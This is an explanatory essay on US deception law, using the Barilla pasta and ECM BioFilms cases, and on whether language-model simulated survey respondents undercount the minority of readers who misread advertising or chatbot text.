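# Do simulated readers miss the minority who misread a text?

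## What does deception law ask about readers, and how can a model stand in for them?

A simulated respondent is a language model prompted to answer survey questions as a person would, and it is called a simulated reader when the questions are about a text. Researchers and companies use simulated respondents in place of human panels because the answers come within seconds and cost little, and some now use them to estimate what a text leads its readers to believe. Regulators and judges applying US deception law need much the same estimate for advertisements and labels. Under the doctrine of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, a text can be unlawful even though most readers understand it correctly. If simulated readers leave out the people who misunderstand, an unlawful text will look lawful.

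Barilla's pasta boxes in the United States used to carry the words "Italy's #1 Brand of Pasta" on the front. The words are true, because Barilla leads the Italian market. But the company makes its American pasta in Iowa and New York, with durum wheat from outside Italy, according to Courthouse News' *Fight over ‘Italy’s #1 brand of pasta’ in hot water* (2025). The side panel disclosed the American origin in small type, but some shoppers still took the front of the box to mean that the ingredients came from Italy. This is a misreading because they took a specific false claim from text that only implied it. The misreading rate is the share of a defined group of readers who do this.

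Two shoppers sued Barilla in 2022, and each side commissioned a survey. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet reports the results in *consumer false advertising plaintiffs can’t use surveys the way competitors can*. The shoppers' expert asked only whether the phrase communicates that the ingredients come from Italy, and 57% of respondents said yes. Barilla's expert repeated the survey with five possible meanings, and respondents could accept more than one. This time 42.3% said yes to Italian ingredients, and 84% said yes to the correct meaning, that the brand is the most popular in Italy. The expert then removed people who seemed confused. Excluding those who believed that a "non-GMO" label means gluten-free lowered the figure for Italian ingredients to 34.2%. Also excluding those who thought the phrase meant that Barilla is Italy's oldest pasta producer lowered it to 27.5%.

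One short phrase produced four misreading rates, the highest about twice the lowest. The rate depends on how the researcher words the question and whom they count as a reader. Anyone who replaces the human panel with a model still has to make both choices.

### The Commission's test

The federal standard comes from the Policy Statement on Deception, a letter that the FTC (1983) sent to Congress. A text is deceptive if it contains a material representation or omission that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. A representation or omission is material if it is likely to affect what people buy or do.

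The first condition requires only that the text be likely to mislead, so the agency need not show that it has deceived anyone. An omission counts when readers needed the missing information to avoid a false belief. The Commission presumes that anything the seller states expressly is material, and it generally treats claims about health or safety as material too. A count of misreaders does not establish materiality. In the pasta case, the shoppers' side ran a separate survey on price and found that the phrase was associated with a 9.9% higher price. The court objected that this figure mixed the effect of the phrase's false meaning with the effect of its true one.

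The agency judges the net impression, the message that a text conveys as a whole, rather than the literal meaning of each sentence. Its standard example is a Listerine label. One line stated that the mouthwash kills germs by the millions, and the next mentioned colds and sore throats. The Commission found that the two lines together conveyed that Listerine cures or prevents colds. Fine print does not necessarily correct a misleading headline, because reasonable people may only glance at the headline.

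The rule that matters most for simulated readers is in a footnote to the letter: "A material practice that misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers is deceptive." A significant minority is less than half of those consumers, but enough to make the text deceptive. A companion rule makes the seller liable for a false message that reasonable people take from a text, even if they also take a true one. Under these rules, the fact that 84% understood Barilla's phrase correctly would not be a defense.

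A reader's interpretation counts only if it is reasonable, though it need not be the only reasonable one or the one that sophisticated buyers would reach. The FTC uses Danish pastry as an example. A few people may believe that it all comes from Denmark, but a baker in Ohio deceives nobody by selling it under that name.

FTC commissioners have disagreed about whether a survey alone can establish that an interpretation is reasonable. One such case involved ECM BioFilms, which sold an additive that it said made plastic biodegradable. The majority relied on surveys of how quickly people expected such plastic to break down, and held that a significant minority had drawn a false conclusion about the time. In *Partial Dissent of Commissioner Maureen K. Ohlhausen*, Ohlhausen objected that the majority had turned a footnote into the rule. She argued that the Commission must first find an interpretation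 reasonable on other grounds, by reference to the average listener or the typical buyer. The footnote then only prevents the seller from using the fact that most people read the text differently as a defense. She added an example that is hard to resolve with a purely numerical rule. About a quarter of the people in one survey believed that an ordinary, untreated plastic bag breaks down within five years, which raises the question of whether the maker of a plain bag deceives them by saying nothing.

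The majority answered that the 1983 letter states the significant-minority rule directly, with no hint that it is an exception, and this view decided the case. The pastry passage partly supports each side. It excuses the baker both because the mistaken customers are few and unrepresentative and because their misunderstanding is unreasonable. A simulated misreading rate, however exact, can help assess only the first reason, because reasonableness is not a matter of counting.

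A text's misreading rate can depend heavily on which readers are counted. When a seller aims a text at a particular audience, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that audience would take it. It judges the marketing of a cure to terminally ill people by how it affects an ordinary terminally ill person, and a drug advertisement for doctors by what doctors know. Suppose that a tenth of all readers are seriously ill, and that 40% of them misread a claim, compared with 2% of everyone else. The misreading rate over all readers is 5.8%, which might look harmless, but if the text targets the seriously ill, the relevant figure is 40%.

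### How many readers are enough

FTC commissioners can find an implied claim without a survey if it is reasonably clear from the text. When they cannot do so with confidence, they require outside evidence. In the ECM opinion, they described well-designed consumer surveys, especially experimental ones, as particularly informative. Simulated readers would have to provide that evidence in cases where experienced people cannot tell from the text how others will interpret it.

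No statute or precedent fixes the share. In the same opinion, the FTC said it had accepted figures from 10% to 22% in earlier cases. The Sixth Circuit reviewed one of them in *Firestone Tire & Rubber Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1973). Firestone had advertised that anyone who buys one of its tires gets a safe tire. In the company's own survey, 15.3% of tire buyers took this to mean that every tire was free of defects or absolutely safe no matter how it was used. The judges said it would be hard to overturn the FTC's finding if the advertisement had misled "15% (or 10%) of the buying public".

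Ohlhausen argues that the majority misuses these precedents. She says that in Firestone and the other cases it cited, the Commission did not find an interpretation reasonable merely because a significant minority held it; usually the Commission had already found the claim on the face of the text, and the survey only confirmed it. Her point weakens the figures as thresholds, since they may not have decided any case alone. They still show that the dispute is over shares well below a quarter of readers.

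### Competitors and consumers

Companies can also sue one another over advertising under the federal Lanham Act. The plaintiff needs no survey if the claim is literally false, but if it is literally true or ambiguous, the plaintiff must show that it deceives, or tends to deceive, a substantial portion of the intended audience. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, worked through the arithmetic of that test in *Novartis Consumer Health, Inc. v. Johnson & Johnson-Merck Consumer Pharmaceuticals Co* (2002), a dispute about the antacid Mylanta Night Time Strength.

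The survey expert in that case divided 432 people into two groups. One group saw the disputed product, and about 30% of them said that it gives relief all night. The control group saw a Mylanta product without "night time" in its name, and fewer than 5% said the same. Subtracting the second figure from the first removes guesses and existing beliefs, and leaves about 25%. Of the people who had received the all-night message, 60% pointed to the product's name, so the judges attributed 60% of 25%, or 15%, to the name alone, and held that this was enough. They also cited cases in which courts had accepted or assumed figures between 20% and 34%. In another case they cited, Coca-Cola's suit against Tropicana, an appeals court had sided with the plaintiff on survey evidence of only 7.5%.

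Still, literal truth sometimes protects the advertiser. Giri and Herscovici (2023), in *The Use of Surveys in Lanham Act Cases*, describe a suit over an infant formula advertised as "1st Choice of Doctors". More doctors did recommend it than any other brand, but some survey respondents thought that most doctors did. The court refused to let a survey decide what the words meant. The sweetener Splenda's slogan, "Made from Sugar", was also true, but another court admitted survey evidence about it, partly because the question there was whether the advertiser had meant to mislead. The infant-formula ruling looked like an outlier for years, until a case about a rum with a Cuban-sounding name and the words "Puerto Rican Rum" on its label gave it new force, as Arnold & Porter's *Havana Club Defense Against Surveys* (2012) explains. The plaintiff's survey in that case found that 18% of consumers were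 misled, according to Kelley Drye's *Third Circuit Indicates Judicial Disenchantment with Consumer Survey Evidence*.

Consumers who sue face a harder task, although their test is worded similarly. The judge who let the Barilla suit go forward in 2022 asked whether "a significant portion" of reasonable consumers could be misled (quoted in Turley, 2022, *Pasta Al Dente or Al Davenport?*). Two rulings of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and neighboring states, make it difficult for plaintiffs to rely on that portion. The first holds that surveys alone cannot make a claim of deception plausible, the National Law Review reports. The second requires courts to consider the rest of the packaging unless the front label is "unambiguously deceptive", a standard that Alston & Bird's *Putting a Finer Point on Fine Print in False Labeling Suits* (2024) says makes these suits harder for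 plaintiffs.

At a 2025 hearing in the pasta case, the judge remarked that if 57% of people read the phrase one way, many others must read it another way, which suggested that it was ambiguous. On that reasoning, even evidence that most people misread a phrase can help the seller. The judge ruled for Barilla on September 30, 2026. He excluded the shoppers' survey because its single question steered people toward the disputed meaning. He also held that the phrase was ambiguous in any event, so the small print on the side settled the matter.

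Tushnet points out that even the lowest of Barilla's own figures would have been more than enough for a competitor suing under the Lanham Act. She explains that courts let a competitor add up the consumers who were misled, however much consumers differ, whereas a consumer suit rests on a presumption that everyone is likely to be deceived. She does not think the stricter standard for consumer suits follows logically from this, and it is hard to see why it would. Still, that standard limits where a simulated misreading rate could matter. A 20% rate could support an FTC case or a competitor's suit but be almost no help in a suit by shoppers who bought the product.

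### How to build a simulated reader

To survey simulated readers about the pasta box, a researcher starts with a persona prompt, which describes the person the model is to answer as. It might describe a 58-year-old woman in Ohio who finished high school, shops once a week and is usually in a hurry. The researcher writes hundreds or thousands of these, often from census figures, so that the set resembles the shoppers of interest. The researcher then adds the text, here the wording of the box or a photograph of it, followed by the question. This method still has all the problems of a human survey. For example, a prompt that offers only the false meaning may steer a model just as the shoppers' expert steered people.

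The model then computes a probability for each way its answer might continue, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely continuation, so a persona with a 45% chance of misreading the box would never misread it. With some randomness, the same persona would misread it in about 45 of 100 runs. Finally, the researcher divides the number of answers that contain the false claim by the total number of answers.

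If persona *i* misreads the text with probability *p*ᵢ, the expected misreading rate among *n* personas is (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*. If 800 of 1,000 personas have a 5% chance of misreading and the other 200, perhaps those in a hurry, have a 55% chance, the expected rate is 15%. Chance will move a single survey's result by about one percentage point either way, or by about a tenth of a point with 100,000 personas in the same proportions.

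That precision can mislead. Suppose that real shoppers in a hurry misread the box nine times out of ten. The true rate is then 22%, and extra draws will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The method depends on the model's probabilities for each kind of reader resembling how those readers behave. That is doubtful in the pasta case, because a hurried shopper may never turn the box over, while a model receives every word the researcher puts in the prompt, including the side panel.

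### Two faults that are easy to confuse

Researchers who compare simulated respondents with people have reported two faults in particular. The first is variance compression, which means that the simulated answers are less spread out than the people's answers. Suppose five shoppers rate how much they expect to enjoy the pasta, from 1 to 7, and answer 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. Five simulated shoppers answer 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5. Both groups average 4, so comparing averages would not reveal the difference. But the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is about 2.3 for the people and 0.6 for the model. Dividing the model's figure by the people's gives the spread ratio, here about 0.28, where 1 would mean no compression. None of these answers is a mistake, because the question has no correct answer.

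Over-accuracy means that simulated respondents answer correctly more often than the people they stand for. It can arise only on questions that have a correct answer. Suppose that 60 of 100 shoppers wrongly believe that the ingredients are Italian, but only 40 of 100 simulated shoppers do. The simulation misses a third of the misreaders, yet its answers are exactly as spread out as the human ones. For a yes-or-no question, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of yes answers. This is 0.49 whether *p* is 0.6 or 0.4, so the spread ratio is 1 and a check for compression alone would not detect the error.

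The two faults can occur together, and they may look alike in the results when most people answer a question correctly, because both can shrink the group that gets it wrong. They still need different fixes. Widening the spread of a model's answers adds disagreement, but it does not ensure that the simulated readers who disagree make the same mistake as real readers.

### Text that no panel could read

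For a single pasta box, it makes sense to ask people. The case for simulated readers is stronger for text written by AI systems, because they produce so much of it. If a chatbot gives a million answers a day, testing each one with as many respondents as the Mylanta survey used would take 432 million interviews daily, more than one for each person in the United States. A human panel could cover at most a small sample of the answers.

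Many such answers also have only one reader, who asked for a particular reason. If a person with cancer asks about a supplement and the chatbot replies that more doctors recommend this brand than any other, the reply may be true but misleading, like the infant-formula slogan. The FTC's approach to targeted audiences suggests judging the reply by how reasonable people in that patient's position would understand it, but no survey firm could assemble such a group for every reply. A persona prompt can describe such a reader at almost no cost.

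A developer could therefore test its chatbot's answers on simulated readers and hold back any answer that more than, say, 10% of them misread. An answer that misleads 15% of real readers would still get through if only 8% of the simulated readers misread it.

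## How do surveys of real people find those who misread, and how many are there?

Researchers have to infer misreadings from people's answers to questions, because they can't observe them directly, and some people would give the same answers without having seen the text. The case against ECM BioFilms, the company with the plastic additive, is a useful example because the record included four surveys about the word "biodegradable" and the FTC's commissioners argued over all of them.

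ECM, a small firm in Ohio, sold pellets that manufacturers mixed into the plastic for bags, straws and shampoo bottles. Some of these products carried its logo, a tree with the words "ECM Biodegradable". For several years the company also promised that the plastic would decompose fully in a landfill within nine months to five years, a claim that every expert in the case rejected. The harder question was what people took "biodegradable" to mean when no time was stated. In *Opinion of the Commission*, McSweeny reasoned for the majority that the word must imply some period, since nearly everything decomposes eventually and a label that applied equally well to ordinary plastic would be useless to buyers. But the word doesn't specify the period, so the FTC had to find out what people assumed.

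### Sixty questions about plastic

The FTC's lawyers hired Shane Frederick, a marketing professor at Yale. He used Google Consumer Surveys, a tool that blocks a web page until the visitor answers a question or pays. Frederick wrote about 60 questions and collected nearly 29,000 responses. Each person answered only one question, so no earlier question could influence the answer. The key questions about plastic received between 200 and 268 responses each.

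Some people saw a picture of a plastic bag with ECM's logo, and others saw the same bag without it. Both groups typed in how long they thought the bag would take to biodegrade. Frederick did the same with a food container, and asked similar questions about a water bottle with and without a generic "biodegradable" label. The table gives the percentage who answered five years or less.

| Product | Usable answers: label / no label | Difference | All answers: label / no label | Difference |
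|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | 56 / 21 | 35 | 44 / 16 | 28 |
| Bag | 57 / 25 | 32 | 41 / 21 | 20 |
| Water bottle | 67–70 / 18 | 49–52 | 44–49 / 13 | 31–36 |

A usable answer had both a number and a unit, such as "two years". Frederick excluded replies like "it depends" and "I don't know", along with the gibberish that some people typed to get past the pop-up. The right-hand columns include all these people, on the assumption that none of them expected the plastic to be gone in five years. Even then, the label raises the share of people who expected this by at least 20 percentage points. With roughly 230 people in each group, chance could move that increase by about eight points either way.

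McSweeny needed little more to reach a conclusion, because twenty points was near the top of the range the FTC had accepted as a significant minority in earlier cases. The belief was also not outlandish, since shoppers have almost certainly never watched a bag decompose and cannot check. There was also evidence that ECM meant to suggest a short time. Its chief executive used to tell customers that if they buried a stick beside the plastic, the plastic would be gone by the time the stick was.

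ECM's own expert, David Stewart, surveyed 400 people by landline telephone and asked how long "something" biodegradable takes to decompose. Of those who named a time, 64% said five years or less. By Stewart's count, the people who gave that answer made up 23% of the whole sample, which McSweeny took as support for the same conclusion.

### What the form of the question does

An open question lets people answer in their own words, and a closed question gives them a list to choose from. A very broad open question can miss most of the people who misread. Stewart began his survey by asking what "biodegradable" means, and ECM stressed that only 3% of answers mentioned a specific time. Frederick replied that few people would mention time if asked what "melt" means, though they have some idea of how long an ice cube lasts. Stewart's data support him. When asked directly, 95% said that biodegradable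 products help the environment, but only about a quarter had mentioned anything like that when explaining the word.

McSweeny found a starker case in an older FTC decision about Aspercreme, a pain-relief cream that contains no aspirin. When people recalled the advertisement without prompting, between 2.9% and 5% said the cream contained aspirin. With prompting, 22.2% said so, compared with 4.8% and 6.3% for two competing products. A researcher who looked only at the unprompted answers would have concluded that almost nobody was misled.

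Closed questions can err in the other direction. In a 2006 survey for the American Plastics Council, people chose from six periods, four of which were a year or less, and 65% picked four years or less. A 2010 survey by the firm Synovate offered periods of up to 40 years and more, but only after telling people that ordinary plastic takes hundreds of years to decompose. The commissioners relied on neither survey. Frederick avoided both problems fairly well by asking specifically about time and letting people supply the number, but the answers still varied with the wording. When he asked how long a biodegradable package *should* take at most, 89% of usable answers were five years or less, compared with 79% when he asked how long it *would* take.

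### Why researchers subtract a control group

Suppose 100 people see a package with a label, and a control group of 100 sees the same package without it. Everyone is asked whether the product has a quality that it actually lacks. In each group, ten people already believed it did, and another 20 pay no attention and answer at random, so about ten of them say yes. The label misleads 15 of the remaining 70 people who see it. In total, 35 people who saw the label say yes, compared with 20 in the control group. The difference, 15, is the number the label misled. Without the control group, a researcher would report 35%, more than double the real effect.

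Subtraction gives the number of people a text adds to those already mistaken, but it does not measure how strongly the text affects people who could still be misled. In the bag experiment, a quarter of those who gave usable answers already believed that a plain bag decomposes within five years. The logo's increase of 32 percentage points had to come from the other 75%, so it changed the answers of about 43% of them.

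The commissioners disagreed about whether the law requires this step. Ohlhausen thought it essential here, because otherwise ECM would be held responsible for confusion about plastic that existed before it sold anything. McSweeny replied that the law contains no such general requirement, and that earlier decisions had accepted open questions without controls. McSweeny's view has some support, because a seller can exploit a mistake it did not cause. In an earlier case, the seller, Telebrands, had relied on claims that viewers remembered from other companies' advertisements, and the FTC concluded that a controlled test probably understated how many people took in the false message. But a researcher who wants to know how a particular text affects its readers has no good substitute for a control group.

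### The dissent and the appeal

Ohlhausen accepted that the case called for an experiment but thought Frederick had run a poor one. Frederick had discarded 28% of the responses. Google guessed people's age, sex and income from their browsing and had no such data for at least 30% of them. Anyone who wanted to get back to a web page could type whatever came to mind. McSweeny pointed out that obvious protest answers made up less than 1% of the total, but a careless answer such as "1 year" looks just like a sincere one.

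One pair of questions suggested that the label led 5% more people to expect decomposition within a year, and another pair suggested 41% more. The 5% figure came from a picture of the bag whose logo was too small to read on many screens. Frederick had therefore also asked a written version, which told people that the bag bore the symbol "ECM biodegradable", and McSweeny relied on that one. Ohlhausen's best point was that the picture was closer to what shoppers experience, and she thought the written version drew attention to the claim. Neither is quite like shopping, since a person holding the bag can read the logo but may not bother to. A simulated reader who receives the label as typed words is always in the position of the people who got the written version.

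Ohlhausen also argued that the majority had arrived at a significant minority by combining favorable choices: five years instead of one, usable answers instead of all answers, and the pairs with the larger effects. The threshold may lie somewhere between 10% and 20%, so a five-point bias at one of these steps can decide a case. Her warning is fair, although the 20-point figure for the bag already counts every response. Her other objection, that a headcount cannot show that an interpretation is reasonable, does not depend on these numbers. The majority had treated the respondents' interpretation as reasonable because the respondents were ordinary adults. McSweeny cited the Aspercreme case as one in which surveys had settled what an advertisement conveyed. Ohlhausen answered that the FTC had referred to "average viewers" in that case and had never mentioned a significant minority.

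ECM appealed to the Sixth Circuit and lost. In *ECM BioFilms, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, Stranch (2017) wrote for the court that it needed to find only "substantial evidence" for the FTC's conclusion, which can be less than the evidence needed to show that the conclusion is more likely true than not. Both surveys met that standard, and since Stewart's was sufficient by itself, the alleged flaws in Frederick's made no difference. ECM had also argued that people who expect plastic to vanish in five years are unreasonable because their belief is unscientific. Stranch rejected this because the test is the public's impression, and even plastics manufacturers had found ECM's five-year promise credible enough to print on their products.

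It is odd that Stewart's survey was enough, because it had no control group and the "something" in his question could have meant a banana peel as easily as a plastic bag. After this decision, a finding based on such a survey will probably survive an appeal, but that doesn't make 23% a good estimate of how many people ECM's logo misled.

### How much do people misunderstand in general?

In the classic 1980 study, Jacob Jacoby, Wayne Hoyer and David Sheluga recruited 2,700 people in 12 shopping malls and showed each of them two short television clips from a set of 60, including advertisements, speeches, news and entertainment. *Consumer Miscomprehension as a Challenge to FTC Prosecutions of Deceptive Advertising* (Preston and Richards, 1986) describes the test. After each clip, people marked six statements as true or false according to what the clip had said or implied. Two of the six were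 accurate, and half concerned explicit facts and half concerned inferences. People got 30% of the answers wrong. Jacoby and Hoyer later extended the work to magazines and other print, and Ohlhausen cites both studies to support the point that, whatever the communication, some people will misunderstand it.

Recent studies of adults report even more errors, on harder material. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at Google in which 4,563 people read excerpts on subjects such as medicine, law and finance, in which they had no training, then answered five-option multiple-choice questions. With the original text in front of them, they chose correctly 44.3% of the time. A language model's simplified version raised this to 48.2%. The researchers chose texts they expected people to find hard,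 so these figures are a poor guide to how often people misread a slogan on a box, but they may be a fair guide to how often people misread a chatbot's answer about a diagnosis or a lease.

Results for privacy policies are similar. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (Ma, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026), 293 parents reviewed the policy of a children's learning app and then took a six-question quiz without looking back. They needed five correct answers to pass. Of the parents who saw the policy as plain text, 17.4% passed at the first attempt. With the best of the six designs, which added illustrated slides after the policy, 41.7% passed. Average scores varied less, from 52% to 63%, and the difference between the slides and the plain text was not statistically reliable.

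A parent who fails a test may have understood four points out of six, so subtracting the pass rate from 100% does not give the misreading rate. Error rates also vary by question. Parents answered the easiest question correctly 78.2% of the time and the hardest only 32.4%. A deception case usually depends on a single claim, and an average over many questions is therefore a poor measure of how many people misread that claim.

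### If every message is misunderstood, is any deceptive?

The American Association of Advertising Agencies paid for the television study because it objected to regulators treating modest levels of misunderstanding as proof that an advertisement misleads. The researchers then suggested that some error is natural to all televised communication. Preston and Richards explain how advertisers could use this as a defense. If people get 30% of everything wrong, advertisers could argue that an advertisement 15% of people misunderstand, like Firestone's, is clearer than most, and that when 40% misunderstand an advertisement, only ten percentage points are due to the advertisement itself.

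Preston and Richards's reply is mostly convincing, although Preston was not a neutral party, since he had often worked for the FTC as a consultant and expert witness. They distinguish misunderstanding, a mismatch between what a message says and what the reader takes from it, from deception, a mismatch between what the reader takes from it and the actual product. A person who correctly understands a lie is deceived without misunderstanding anything. Preston and Richards reviewed 53 FTC advertising cases from the early 1980s and could classify 350 of the alleged false meanings. In 172 of these, about half, the advertisement stated the falsehood outright, so natural error among readers could not excuse it.

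They argue that errors about implied claims are not random. In data from one of Preston's earlier experiments, people made mistakes 65% of the time when the mistake favored the advertiser and 20% when it did not. One advertisement said that doctors recommend rest, fluids and aspirin for colds, and 87% of people accepted that doctors recommend *Bayer* aspirin. An advertiser who knows this can leave the false claim out and let readers infer it. But the gap probably exaggerates the effect. Every favorable mistake was a plausible inference, while many of the unfavorable ones involved getting wrong something the advertisement plainly stated, which is a harder mistake to make.

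Preston and Richards therefore propose a different benchmark: the error that would remain if the advertiser had written the message as clearly as possible. They guessed that this would be far below 30% but had no measurements. The Google trial partly supports them. Its simplified texts were supposed to keep all the information in the originals, and accuracy on the biomedical ones rose by 14.6 points, and by 38 points on one question. Clearer writing can evidently remove a good deal of error. But across all subjects accuracy rose by only 3.9 points, and more than half of the answers were still wrong.

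A control group answers most of the advertisers' objection because it measures the background error for the specific question being asked, so researchers don't need an average from unrelated television clips. The background error was between 13% and 21% for ECM's products when every answer was counted, and about 5% or 6% for Aspercreme. To apply the benchmark that Preston and Richards want, researchers could show the control group the plainest truthful wording of the claim instead of no claim at all. The objection is a fair one against a raw percentage measured without a control group, like Stewart's 23%.

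### How much of the error is guessing or inattention?

If a simulated survey finds fewer misreaders than a human one, the simulation may have missed people whom the text misled, or only those who guessed or were not paying attention. We cannot tell which from the human totals. If everyone who does not know an answer picks at random among *k* options, and *c* is the share of correct answers, then the share who know the answer is (*c* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*). For the television study, with two options and 70% correct, this gives 40%. The other 60% would have been guessing, and nobody would have held a false belief. If nobody guessed, all the wrong answers, 30% of the total, were real misunderstandings. Several marketing researchers questioned the 30% figure soon after it appeared, partly because of the true-or-false format.

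The same formula suggests that people in the Google trial knew about 30% of the answers when they read the original texts. Here the choice of wrong answer could help separate guesses from misreadings. Guessers would spread the 56% of wrong answers evenly, about 14% on each of the four wrong options. If 40% of people had picked the same wrong option, they would almost certainly have shared a misreading. Comparisons of simulated readers with people should therefore include how often each group picks the specific false claim, not only how often each is wrong.

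In three of the six designs, parents who failed the privacy quiz learned which questions they had missed, reviewed the material and tried again. They corrected roughly half of their wrong answers, so some of the first errors were probably careless. But even in the best of these groups, they also changed about a fifth of their right answers to wrong ones, which suggests that some of those right answers had been lucky guesses. Of the parents who missed the hardest question the first time, 68.5% missed it again.

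When a survey has a control group, respondents who ignore the survey shrink the measured difference between the groups. Suppose a fifth of respondents answer at random, half of them yes. Among the rest, 30% of those who see the text accept the false claim, compared with 5% of those who see the control version. The survey will then record 34% and 14%, a difference of 20 points. A simulation that reproduced only the attentive people would report 30% and 5%, a difference of 25 points. Its raw misreading rate would be lower than the survey's only because it leaves out the random answers, and its net rate, after subtracting the control group's, would be higher. If a share *q* of both groups ignores the survey, the measured difference is (1 − *q*) times the difference among attentive people. Inattentive respondents may therefore explain why a simulated misreading rate is lower than the human rate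 before subtraction, but they cannot explain why it is lower afterwards.

Whether forgetting counts as misreading depends on how people use the text. Guidroz and colleagues found that accuracy fell by up to about nine points when people could not look back at the text. A buyer holding a label can reread it, so errors of this kind are mostly a product of the survey. But someone may act on a television advertisement days after seeing it, and in that case forgetting is part of how the advertisement misleads.

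Skimming the text itself is different, because people also do it outside the survey. Half of the parents who saw the plain-text privacy policy spent ten seconds or less on it. Those in that group who admitted not fully reading it spent an average of 6.5 seconds on it and answered 42% of the questions correctly, compared with 52% for the whole group. Ma and colleagues report that in the designs that let parents agree whatever their score, 97.3% of those who failed the quiz agreed to the policy anyway. The FTC allows for readers who only glance at a text, so their errors can count toward deception. If simulated readers take in the whole text and avoid these errors, they will underestimate how many people misread it.

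## How much less do simulated respondents vary than people?

In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave the language model GPT-3 descriptions of real Americans and found that its answers reproduced the attitudes of different groups in national surveys. A year later James Bisbee and colleagues reported that simulated answers could match the average of people's answers but vary less than those answers did.

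Newer studies measure how much less simulated respondents vary than people do, and some also show whether the missing variation is between demographic groups or within them. A persona prompt can only describe recorded traits such as age, schooling and income, and two shoppers who share those traits may read the same pasta box differently.

### A thousand Americans and their simulations

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 US adults individually. The paper's November 2026 version uses Anthropic's frontier model Claude Opus 5.5. Each participant first spent about two hours telling an AI voice interviewer about their life and views. They then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real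 money, and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, and gave the same answer to the General Social Survey questions 79.5% of the time.

The model then answered as each person. When it knew only their demographics, such as age, race and political orientation, it matched 60.4% of their answers. Giving everybody the sample's most common answer would have matched 59.3%. With the interview and the person's other survey answers in the prompt, the model matched 72.8%. The researchers had removed the questions it was predicting and any that repeated an interview question.

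The match rate is a poor measure of variation, because always giving the most common answer achieves a rate of 59.3% with no variation. Park and colleagues therefore measured eight distortions that earlier studies had reported.

| Measure | Demographics only | Interview and survey added | People | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the average answer, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
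| Spread ratio | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Distance between answer distributions, in steps on the scale | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Average strength of correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Share of all variation that lies along one axis | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Average strength of correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
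| Lean toward the choice that earns most in the games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

A spread ratio of 0.70 means the simulated answers have only about half the variance of the real ones, because variance is the square of the standard deviation. The richer prompts raise this to about three quarters. Across the eight measures, they close a median of 53.5% of the gap between the demographic simulation and people.

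The researchers narrowed the gap further by fine-tuning a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the same questions. This closed a median of 69.3% of the gap, compared with 28% when they fine-tuned it on demographics alone, so most of the benefit depended on having more information about each person.

Neither prompting nor fine-tuning made the simulated players behave more like people in the games, which involved sharing money, trusting a partner or contributing to a common pot. The prompted model tended to make the choice that earned the most, however much information it was given about the person. After fine-tuning, the simulated players were too generous instead, and nearly all of them made the same choice.

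A simulation whose respondents vary too little can exaggerate the difference between two versions of a text, such as a draft and a control. Researchers usually express the size of an effect as the difference between two groups divided by the spread of the answers, so compressed answers make effects look larger. But if the answers were as compressed in the experiments as in the survey, this would inflate effects only about 1.4 times, far less than the 8.2 times that Park and colleagues found, so the model must also have reacted more strongly than people to what the experimenters changed. In one experiment people barely reacted (0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be chance), while the demographic simulation showed a clear effect of 0.23.

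Three of the researchers founded Simile, which develops such simulations, and two others have a stake in Simile or a similar business. The researchers collected the data before either company existed. They report that richer prompts eliminate none of the eight distortions.

### The typical answer for a profile

The spread ratio combines two kinds of variation, which Suchecki and Florès (2026) separated in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They wrote a persona prompt for each of 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each prompt listed 31 facts: the person's country, nine circumstances such as age and health, and 21 of their own answers about values, such as how much they care about nature or following rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 questions about trust, politics, immigration, climate, religion and similar subjects.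 They were asked each question separately, so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

Suppose people rate their trust in strangers from 0 to 10. Retired villagers in one country average 4 and young city-dwellers in another average 7. This is variation between profiles. Among the villagers, some answer 1 and others 8, which is variation within a profile. If *Y* is the answer and *X* the profile, the total variance is the sum of the two:

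Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y* | *X*]) + E[Var(*Y* | *X*)]

Here E[*Y* | *X*] is the average answer of people with profile *X*. Suchecki and Florès estimated the first term by predicting answers from the 31 facts, and treated the remaining variance as the second. The table gives averages over the 15 questions, with the total variance of the human answers set to 1.

| Variance | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
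|---|---|---|---|
| Between profiles | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Within profiles | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

If the models answered like a randomly chosen person with the given profile, their columns would match the first one. If they always gave the true average answer for the profile, their variation would be 0.192 between profiles and zero within them, for a spread ratio of √0.192, or about 0.44. The models are closer to the second case in that they lose most of the variation within profiles, but their answers also differ far too much between profiles.

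This exaggeration hides much of the lost variation. Gemini produces less than a third of the variation found among people with the same profile, and GPT-5-mini produces less than a fifth. Yet Gemini's total variance corresponds to a spread ratio of roughly 0.93, which most researchers would find reassuring.

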